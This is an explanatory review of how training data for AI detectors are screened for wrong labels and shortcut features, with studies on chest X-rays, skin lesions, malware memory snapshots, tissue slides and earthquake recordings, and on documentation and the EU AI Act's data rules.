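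Suppose that of 100 films labelled as diseased, 72 are probably diseased, eight are probably healthy and 20 reach neither the threshold for disease nor the one for health. The program scales the 72 and the eight up to 90 and ten, so that they total 100, and estimates that ten labels are wrong. It can then mark the ten films with the lowest probability of disease for removal or a second reading. MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, a course page on the method, reports more than 100,000 label problems in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

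Northcutt and colleagues prove that their confident learning method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of each labelling error depends only on the true class. Leopards can be mislabelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard must be equally likely to be mislabelled "jaguar". Errors in medical labels rarely meet this condition, since radiologists miss small tumours more often than large ones.

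A shortcut can also hide label errors. If staff at one hospital labelled every tagged film as diseased, the model would learn to do the same. Its probabilities would agree with the wrong labels, so the program would flag few of them.

Chaudhry and colleagues observed that in practice confident learning leaves many wrong labels undetected. Their alternative, ALED, uses the values in the network's last internal layer. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to these values for each class, with a technique that outliers hardly affect, and then calculates for each film

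Λ = likelihood under the other label / likelihood under the given label

ALED flags films whose Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. On several sets of medical images, it found considerably more of the wrong labels without a larger share of false alarms. But it relies on a network trained on the same labels, so a strong shortcut could mislead it too.

Some developers have radiologists review every image. In *Neural Network Detection of Pacemakers for MRI Safety*, two radiologists looked at every film. Most of the films they removed showed a pacemaker but were in the group without one, perhaps because another hospital had implanted it. In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, at least three radiologists checked each chest film, and the researchers excluded 159,491 films because at least one radiologist thought the description did not fit the image. The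 radiologists could reject a diagnosis but not add one, so this review could not correct films on which the original reader had missed something. It may also have removed many of the difficult cases that occur in clinical use.

### Harmless cases that nobody verified

Confident learning assumes that most labels are right. Chudasama and colleagues question this assumption for the files labeled harmless in malware collections, which often have that label only because someone saved them in a particular folder.

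Chudasama and colleagues examined MalVol-25, which contains pairs of memory snapshots from the same virtual computer, one clean and one infected. Its creators had inspected the clean snapshots by hand but recorded no independent check that these were free of suspicious activity. Chudasama and colleagues applied a simple set of readable rules that look for signs such as injected code (code that one program has placed in another's memory). The rules flagged all 15 clean snapshots in one selection and all 18 in a larger one. At least 11 of the 15 got one of the two highest risk ratings. The clean snapshots averaged slightly more signs of injected code than the infected ones, 11.7 compared with 10.9.

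This doesn't show that the supposedly clean computers were infected, because security software also injects code into other programs, and memory changes while a tool is copying it, which can produce a snapshot of a state that never existed. The researchers could not tell which explanation applied, and they stress that their own rules are also unvalidated. They did show that nobody knows whether these computers were clean, so the false-alarm rate of a detector tested on them has no clear meaning.

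The problem extends beyond one small dataset. In CIC-MalMem-2022, all 29,298 harmless records show at least one injected region of memory, as do 53% of the harmless records in a published sample from a third collection. Only checks of the labels and of single features exposed the fault. Common checks of the model would not have revealed it, because on CIC-MalMem-2022 the detectors' probabilities matched the labels almost perfectly and hardly any cases fell in the uncertain range.

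Chudasama and colleagues add fields to each record for whether and why the rules contradict the label, and whether the case is fit for training. They also propose fields that only the dataset's creator can fill in: which computer the snapshot came from, which security tools were running, and whether and how someone verified that the computer was clean.

### Labels made with an AI's help

Developers can save money by having non-experts label images with suggestions from an AI. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the apparent benefit of these suggestions depends on the labels used to measure it. They had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a classifier, at least 28 days apart. The classifier had been trained on other X-rays from the same public repository. When using the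 classifier, the students answered first, then saw its prediction and a heat map, and could change their answers.

The classifier raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the repository's labels. But a radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded the same 50 X-rays and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy measured against this panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

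Baltay and colleagues also compared the students' answers just before and just after they saw the classifier's prediction:

| X-rays | Changed to the repository's label | Changed away from it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 that the panel found indeterminate | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| 27 others | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |

The classifier thus moved students towards the repository's labels most strongly where those labels were hardest to defend. If a developer used the students' answers as training data, the next detector could learn the repository's conventions from answers that seemed to be independent human judgments. This would look like an improvement when the detector was checked against the repository.

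The study does not establish which labels were right. Panel members often disagreed with one another before discussing the cases, and they tended to grade arthritis as more severe than the repository did. The study also does not show that the classifier had copied the repository's mistakes, since the classifier agreed with the repository less often on the images the panel disputed than on the rest. The study does suggest that developers should record whether annotators saw an AI's suggestion, and keep the answer they gave before seeing it.

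### Features that track the label

Even with correct labels, a feature can be much more common in one class. A standard measure is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease with and without the feature. In the original tag example, the odds are 90 to 45 with a tag and 10 to 855 without one, so the odds ratio is

(90/45) / (10/855) = 171

A value of 1 would mean that the tag is unrelated to disease. The difficult part is listing the features to count.

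*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for surface patterns that predict labels in text data. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A program then runs each line on the data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data.

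UNMASK then checks whether a trained classifier uses the pattern. It first tests whether the classifier tends to choose the label that usually goes with the pattern even in cases where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. If so, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and UNMASK measures how far the classifier's probability for that label falls.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of the ten patterns that UNMASK selected, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern influenced neither, even though its odds ratio was about 10. Both models had learned the task from the same examples, so the difference shows that pretraining matters. Ravuru and Srivastava credit RoBERTa's stronger pretraining with its greater resistance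 to shortcuts based on shared words.

Film reviews gave a different result. In each of two collections, UNMASK found ten words or patterns that predicted whether a review was favourable, but none of those it could test passed the check for reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words predict the label by expressing the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. A program that only counts cannot distinguish such a word from a shortcut, or a shadow on the lung from a tag, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which is which.

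In a dataset of online comments that its creators had labelled for toxicity and for eight groups of people, UNMASK's patterns covered six of the groups but missed men and women. UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express, so it misses those based on topic or writing style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect may be too large.

### Removing or balancing a feature

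Dropping all 135 tagged films would leave only ten diseased ones, which is too few to train on. Balancing the tag across diseased and healthy films keeps more of the diseased ones. If the developer keeps all 100 diseased films, all 45 tagged healthy films and five untagged healthy ones, the tag is on 90% of both groups and no longer predicts disease by itself. This discards 850 healthy films. The exclusion argument also doesn't apply to a balanced feature, because the network could still learn, for instance, that a tag together with a certain exposure means disease, so an auditor would still have to test for it.

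Erasing a text tag from an X-ray avoids having to discard the film. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a set of tools that does this for chest X-rays. Radiologists and data scientists first listed features that might act as shortcuts. The software replaces text with a plausible background, evens out differences in brightness and contrast between manufacturers, corrects rotation, crops borders and marks unsuitable films for review or exclusion. The researchers used data from 39 centres in seven countries, with two datasets for development and three others for testing.

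AutoQC removed all the text from 88.5% of the films, and another 8.9% had none. It left some or all of the text on 2.7%, and on about 0.5% it painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. If a similar tool for tags failed equally often, it would leave about four of the 135 tags. A developer who wants to claim that the tag is absent therefore has to check the results and remove any tags that remain.

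Selby and colleagues tested the effect of erasing text by training networks to recognise X-rays taken from the front. The network trained on unaltered films became less accurate when the text was removed, which suggests that it had partly relied on the text. Networks trained without text did well whether the text had been replaced with background or covered with black boxes. The exclusion argument predicts these results, although recognising the direction of an X-ray is much easier than finding disease.

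AutoQC also showed that the information stored with a film can't replace looking at it. The field for the view described it in only 56.5% of the films, and in 2.9% of those it would have led a developer to label a side view as a frontal one. Such errors can matter. The pacemaker detector's developers found that side views were more common among patients with pacemakers, but left them in because their protocol allowed it. They later concluded that accepting only frontal views would have been better. Because they published this, an auditor at least knows to test whether side views influence the detector.

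### Writing the decisions down

An auditor can use an exclusion only if someone recorded it. The record of where a training case and its label came from, and what people did to them, is called provenance. For the hospital tag, a useful entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Metal tag at the edge of the film |
| Search | Two people looked at all 1,000 films |
| Result | 135 tags, 90 of them on diseased films |
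| Action | Software replaced the tags with background |
| Check | Four traces remained, and staff removed those films |
| Stand-ins | Contrast still identifies the hospital |
| Pretraining | Everyday photographs, not searched for tags |
| Data versions | Identifiers of the dataset before and after the change |

With this entry, an auditor can be fairly confident that the detector did not learn to rely on the tag, and knows that the machine's contrast still needs testing.

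Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are a common form of documentation. They describe a dataset's purpose, collection method, suitable uses and known limitations. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, object that people usually fill in such documents by hand after development is finished, in a form that computers can't process. By then, staff may have forgotten why they excluded certain images.

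The AI Model Passport collects much of this information automatically during development. It covers the source of the data, each cleaning step with its settings and software, and the people involved. If radiologists outlined tumours for the training data, the record should include their expertise and years of experience, which may affect the quality of the outlines. The passport also gives datasets and models verifiable identities, so an auditor can confirm that the detector in the clinic is the one described. Kalokyri and colleagues demonstrated the passport on a network that outlines lesions in prostate scans, using data from more than 14,300 patients.

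To limit storage, the passport records details of only the final model, so an auditor could not tell from it whether the developer had tried five ways of excluding films and kept the one with the best test result. Labels can also be wrong even when the record is complete. A passport for a detector trained on MalVol-25 could accurately document the origin of every snapshot labeled clean, and still no one would know whether the computers were clean.

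### What the AI Act requires of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Providers must manage the whole data process, including where the data come from and how they are labelled and cleaned. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take suitable measures against those biases. These duties start on the postponed dates given earlier.

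Checking training data for bias can require sensitive information. A developer can't check whether ethnicity correlates with the label without knowing the patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains that the Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for using such data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias.

Providers must also describe their data in the system's technical documentation, where relevant in the form of datasheets. The description covers where the data came from, how the provider selected them, and how people labelled and cleaned them. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, compared with a minimum of six months for logs.

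The Act doesn't list the features that a provider must search for, so a provider could document its films carefully without considering hospital tags. The technical documentation is also meant for regulators, so a hospital that wants to know which features the developer excluded may have to arrange access to that list when it buys the system.

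## What happens when detectors are retrained on screened data

In experiments that compare detectors trained with and without screening, screening usually weakens the detector's response to the feature that its developer removed. Some response often remains, even though the detector should stop responding to that feature.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In a widely used public collection of skin images, a coloured patch for calibrating the camera appears in many pictures of harmless lesions but in none of cancers. A classifier can therefore learn to use the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tried to remove this shortcut by screening 29,967 images.

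Their tool uses a captioning model that they trained, mostly on pictures of plants and animals, to write descriptions that fit one picture better than the others. When they gave it skin images, it wrote phrases such as "green circular patch" without being told to look for patches. The researchers grouped similar phrases and kept the ten groups that best picked out a set of images known to contain patches. They then removed the 6,463 training images that matched these groups most closely and retrained the classifier.

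The tool found 83.4% of the images with a patch, and 95.5% of the images it flagged had one. To test the classifiers, the researchers pasted patches onto images of cancers that each classifier had recognised. The original classifier then missed 74.9% of them and the retrained one missed 59.9%, so screening reduced the miss rate by only a fifth.

One likely reason is that some patches remained. If the tool's hit rates apply to the training images, about 1,230 images with patches stayed in the data. All of them showed harmless lesions, so patches still perfectly predicted "benign" even though they were rarer.

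The other likely reason is that the researchers retrained only the last step of the classifier. Before that step, a frozen network (one whose weights stay fixed) measures how well an image matches each phrase on a list, and the last step takes a weighted sum of these measurements. The list stayed the same, and a patch can change how well an image matches phrases that aren't about patches. Suppose that adding an orange circle lowers an image's match with "dark, irregular border" from 0.30 to 0.25, and that this phrase has a weight of 40. The sum z then falls by 2, which lowers a cancer score of 0.80 to 0.35. This could happen even if no training image contained a patch.

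An earlier experiment came close to testing that case. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used 21,804 skin images, 8,973 of which had patches. They had software paint artificial skin over every patch in the training data instead of discarding images, and they retrained only the network's final layers.

Pasted patches changed the original classifier's verdict on 69.5% of the cancers and the retrained classifier's on 33.5%. These percentages include cancers that the classifiers missed even without a patch. To compare the two experiments, the next table includes only cancers that the classifier recognised before the researchers added a patch. The figures for painting over patches follow from the sensitivities that Nauta and colleagues report.

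| Screening method | Missed because of a patch, before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged images | 74.9% | 59.9% |
| Paint over every patch | 78% | 39% |

Painting over the patches halved the fault, so more thorough removal probably helps, although the two experiments also used different networks. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the pasted patches had caused errors by hiding part of the lesion. When they painted skin over the same places instead, the scores changed much less, so the patches themselves must have caused most of the errors. They suspect that the retrained classifier was unreliable on patches because it had never seen any.

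Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, measured how much a completely clean training set can help. They trained one network on clean chest X-rays and others on X-rays with an added shortcut, either noise or one of two kinds of square, that always accompanied the same diagnosis. On clean test X-rays, the network trained on clean images had an AUC of 0.754. The network trained with noise had an AUC of 0.491, and those trained with squares had AUCs of 0.599 and 0.704.

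The network trained on clean data was still vulnerable to noise. Adding noise to the test films lowered its AUC to 0.709, and the researchers think this was partly because noise destroys useful texture. Adding squares barely changed the AUC, but some verdicts may still have changed, because the AUC stays the same if every score falls by the same amount.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that frozen networks are increasingly common in medical imaging. It describes a detector for collapsed lungs that was built on a large pretrained network and relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. The detector was overconfident on films with a drain and underconfident on films without one. The underconfidence matters more for triage, because patients without a drain may still need treatment.

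### Looser rules for tissue images

Developers may want to relax their screening rules to get more training data. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) did this with a detector for faults in microscope slides, such as air bubbles, pen marks and folds in the tissue, and report the results in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*.

The detector learns only from clean tissue. Its network learns to predict the noise that a program has added to an image, and it usually does this worse on anything unlike its training images. A large prediction error therefore suggests a fault in the slide. The researchers measured how well the errors separate faults from clean tissue with

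d = (average error on faults − average error on clean tissue) / pooled standard deviation

Each of the 2,185 images in the standard training set had to contain enough tissue and no marked fault. With this set, d for air bubbles was between 1.35 and 1.55 across the improved versions of the detector. The researchers then used four times as many images and loosened the rules in stages. At the loosest setting, d was −1.31, which means that bubbles had lower errors on average than clean tissue and so appeared more normal. If the errors follow bell curves of equal width, a random bubble would have a higher error than a random piece of clean tissue only 18% of the time, compared with about 85% under the original rules.

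Moutselos and Maglogiannis explain that the looser rules let in images that were mostly empty background, which resembles an air bubble. This is plausible, but they changed the rules and the amount of data together. Training on an equally small set chosen under the loose rules would have shown whether the rules alone caused the difference.

Even under strict rules, the detector found only 4% to 5% of tissue folds on 281 slides from another collection, down from 47%, and every version the researchers tested there failed in the same way. The folds in the new slides were smaller and thinner, and the experts who marked them had used different categories. The researchers suspect that each kind of fault needs its own detector setting, which screening the training images would not provide.

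### Clear earthquake signals against random ones

A detector may improve after screening for reasons unrelated to the quality of the cases. It may have trained for longer on each case, or the developer may have tested it only on easy cases. *Does High Signal-to-Noise Ratio Identify Better Training Data for Seismic Deep Learning?* (Yu, Liu and Cai, 2026) reports comparisons designed to separate these effects. The study uses earthquake recordings, but developers who discard blurred X-rays face the same problem.

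Seismologists often discard weak recordings using the signal-to-noise ratio, 20 × log₁₀(signal/noise), where both quantities are wave amplitudes. In one experiment, networks estimated how fast waves travel along the Earth's surface between pairs of stations. The strict cut-off was 6.78, which means that the signal had to be about 2.2 times as strong as the noise. The researchers compared the screened records with a random selection of the same size and with all the available records. Every network received 585 training updates, and the errors are averages over three runs:

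| Training data | Station pairs | Error on all test records (km/s) | Error on clear test records (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 9,929 | 0.0406 | 0.0373 |
| Random selection | 9,929 | 0.0418 | 0.0426 |
| Everything | 29,788 | 0.0405 | 0.0414 |

Screening beat random selection, but on the full range of test records it did no better than using all the data. A developer who had also screened the test data would have seen a 10% improvement over using all the data, and might have expected the same in practice. On the full test, random selection did better than screening after five passes through the training data, but worse after 15.

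In a second task, networks had to find when earthquake waves arrived. Screening gave no consistent benefit on the full range of test records. In one comparison, the researchers matched the screened and unscreened records by distance from the earthquake, and the F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.7395 and 0.7392.

These results cover two collections of recordings and one type of network for each task. They also concern screening for clarity, which is different from removing a known shortcut. Yu and colleagues propose a six-step check for any screening score, which a hospital that wants to exclude blurred chest films could apply like this:

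| Step | For blurred chest films |
|---|---|
| Define the score and what it removes | State how the software measures blur, where the cut-off is, and whether one blurred film excludes the whole patient |
| State the intended benefit | Fewer missed tumours on all the films that the hospital takes, including blurred ones |
| Compare with a random set of equal size and with the full set | Train on 6,000 sharp films, 6,000 random films and all 10,000, with the same number of updates |
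| Find out which cases disappear, and test whether this explains the result | Count the patients who were too ill to stand, then repeat the comparison with equal numbers of them |
| Fix the training rules before testing, and test every detector on the same cases | Choose when to stop training on separate films, then test on all films and on sharp ones |
| Measure the effect on the final decision | Count missed tumours and false alarms after radiologists have acted on the verdicts |

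The comparison with a random set matters most for a small gain like the one in the earthquake study. Xiang and colleagues' 15-point improvement on skin images is much larger, and removing 6,463 images at random would probably not have produced it, but they did not report that comparison.

### Correcting the detector instead of the data

A developer can also correct the finished detector without changing the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on difficult datasets. Most of the datasets had only 800 training images, and in the hardest versions the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images, leaving only eight in each class where it did not.

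Deep feature reweighting is the correction closest to screening. It selects a balanced set from the data and retrains only the last layer on it. RR-ClArC, a method based on concept activation vectors, penalises the network during further training if its output changes in the direction of the shortcut.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds new cases. An image generator alters each training image until the detector changes its verdict, and a judge decides whether the altered image belongs to the other class. If it doesn't, the detector has responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

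Delzer and Bender measured success by averaging accuracy over four groups: each of the two classes, with and without the shortcut. A detector that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Balanced last layer | RR-ClArC | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces; strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
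| Cancer in tissue; colour typical of one hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| The same tissue task with a weaker shortcut | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Balancing did worst where it left the fewest images. In the first four rows it kept only 32 of the 800, and the detectors usually classified those correctly already, so they had little to learn from them. For the follicles it kept 372 images and worked much better. The method's developers recommend using images the detector has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender did not do this because they wanted to give every method the same data.

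Adding altered cases was the best method in six of nine tests, although here too the researchers retrained only the last layer, so freezing the rest of the network doesn't always prevent a correction. The type of retraining data may explain the difference. When a developer removes every patch from the skin images, nothing in the training corrects how the classifier responds to patches. If the data instead include cancers with patches, each one misclassified as benign shifts the weights towards ignoring the patch. Pasting patches onto images of both classes might therefore work better than removing them, but Nauta and colleagues did not try this.

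One drawback of the method is how many pictures need judging. Delzer and Bender generated four altered pictures for each of 1,000 images, including 200 for validation, and used a network trained on unbiased data as the judge. A hospital without such a network would need an expert to look at 4,000 pictures. Also, no correction was best on every task. The smallest groups had only two validation images each, so a group's accuracy could be only 0%, 50% or 100%, which made it hard to choose the best settings.

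Delzer and Bender did not retrain a whole network on screened data, so their results can't show whether screening the data or correcting the detector later works better. In some of their tasks, a developer could not remove the shortcut, because every tissue image has a colour and every follicle has a size. The developer would have to balance the feature, alter the images or correct the detector.

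Boland and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train a small "teacher" network on a carefully screened part of the data, then train the main network on the unscreened data while making its predictions, including those from its middle layers, match the teacher's. On ordinary chest films, the main network reached AUCs of 0.741 to 0.763, about the same as a network trained on entirely clean films. When only the final predictions had to match, the AUC on films with the shortcut fell from 0.69–0.76 to 0.61–0.68. This approach could save a lot of work because the developer has to screen only part of the data.

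For networks that cannot be changed, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* proposes adjusting the scores separately for cases with and without the shortcut. The developer must then know which cases contain the shortcut, for example which X-rays show a chest drain.

### Shortcuts that nobody listed and features with stand-ins

Boland and colleagues consider it impractical to track every possible shortcut in medical data, partly because hospitals record information about their images differently.

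Both the skin and tissue experiments turned up other possible shortcuts. When Nauta and colleagues painted over random parts of skin images, the cancer score dropped sharply in a few cases where the paint covered ruler marks, which are more common in pictures of cancers. Delzer and Bender looked for the hospital's colour in the tissue images with SpRAy, a tool that groups images with similar heat maps. In one dataset, it instead grouped images with a black bar across them. By chance, the researchers' small sample had the bar in only one class.

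Such discoveries are a reason to search the data more than once, including after removing something. They also weaken any claim that a dataset is free of shortcuts. A developer can reasonably claim only to have searched for particular features using a particular method.

Other features may also stand in for a removed one, as image contrast did for the hospital tag. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital markers, differences in image resolution, and patients' demographics among the possible shortcuts.

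In 2022, for example, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, although experts could not say what in the images revealed it. Deleting the race field from patients' records therefore does not remove the information from the training data, and developers cannot mask a feature that nobody can locate. Stand-ins may also explain why cropping the films did not help DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detector.

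Removing a shortcut can still help when stand-ins for it remain, though they are a good reason not to rely on removal alone. If a hospital marker identifies the hospital perfectly and the image resolution identifies it only 70% of the time, removing the marker leaves a weaker shortcut. The developer can measure how much information about the hospital is left by training a separate network to predict the hospital from the screened images.

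### Losing unusual cases and trusting the screening tool

Screening for clarity can remove one kind of case more than others. In the earthquake study, the strict rule for surface waves kept a third of the station pairs and reduced the typical distance between stations from 426.5 to 305.6 km. Signals weaken with distance, so the rule discarded many valid long-distance records along with the poor ones. The blur rule in the hospital example might similarly exclude very sick patients, because staff often take their films at the bedside.

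The harm from screening depends on how the detector is used. The screened networks did well on clear signals, so a company that sees only clear signals might accept worse performance on other signals. Developers of a triage system have less control over which cases it receives, and the patients whose films are hardest to take may also be the most urgent. These developers should at least report separate results for the kinds of cases that screening made rarer in the training data.

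Screening tools are often neural networks themselves. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their tool inherits biases from its language model's training data. Its phrases are easy to read, but the frozen network's decision about which images match "green circular patch" is no easier to explain than a detector's verdict. The researchers also needed to know which images came from the set with patches to choose the right phrases. The tool can suggest a shortcut that nobody has named, but a person still has to recognise it as a shortcut.

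SpRAy had more difficulty. It separated the groups almost perfectly in the artificial pictures of squares, but in one set of faces it put 30 unsmiling people in the group with the unusual watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced their results.

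People can check what a screening tool has done without understanding how it works. If 5% of the images it kept still contain a patch, a random sample of 60 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one with a patch. Looking at a sample of the removed images would show what else the tool discarded. These checks are easier than auditing a cancer detector because anyone can see a coloured patch, while confirming a cancer may take a biopsy. They don't help with features that people can't see.

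### Sturdier detectors and easier audits

These experiments test whether screening makes detectors more robust, meaning that their verdicts stay accurate when a shortcut changes or disappears. None of the experiments measures whether screening makes verdicts easier to audit, for example by comparing how quickly or accurately auditors find faults in a detector trained on screened data and in one trained on unscreened data.

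A more robust detector may even be harder to audit, although patients would be better off with it. When a patch reverses 75% of the verdicts on cancers, an auditor who tries it on two images has a 94% chance of seeing the effect. If better screening reduced the rate to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 images for the same chance.

In Nauta and colleagues' experiment, a pasted patch still changed a third of the verdicts on cancers, even though software had painted over every patch in the training images. An auditor who relied on the screening record might have concluded that patches no longer mattered and skipped the test. Once a test had revealed the fault, the record would help the auditor look for the cause outside the screened images, such as in the frozen layers.

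The tissue study offers some evidence that records make faults easier to trace. Moutselos and Maglogiannis knew which admission rules they had loosened, so when the detector began to treat bubbles as normal, they could look for a cause in the images the new rules had let in. But they were investigating their own changes, which is much easier than auditing someone else's detector.

Searching for a shortcut may help an auditor more than removing it does. In Nauta and colleagues' data, 46% of the harmless lesions and none of the cancers had a patch. Anyone who knows this will think of pasting a patch onto an image of a cancer, whether or not the developer has removed the patches from the training data. An experiment would therefore need four groups of auditors, who receive detectors trained on screened or unscreened data, with or without a record of what the developer found. If the record helped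 equally with both kinds of detector, developers could make audits easier just by publishing what they had counted.
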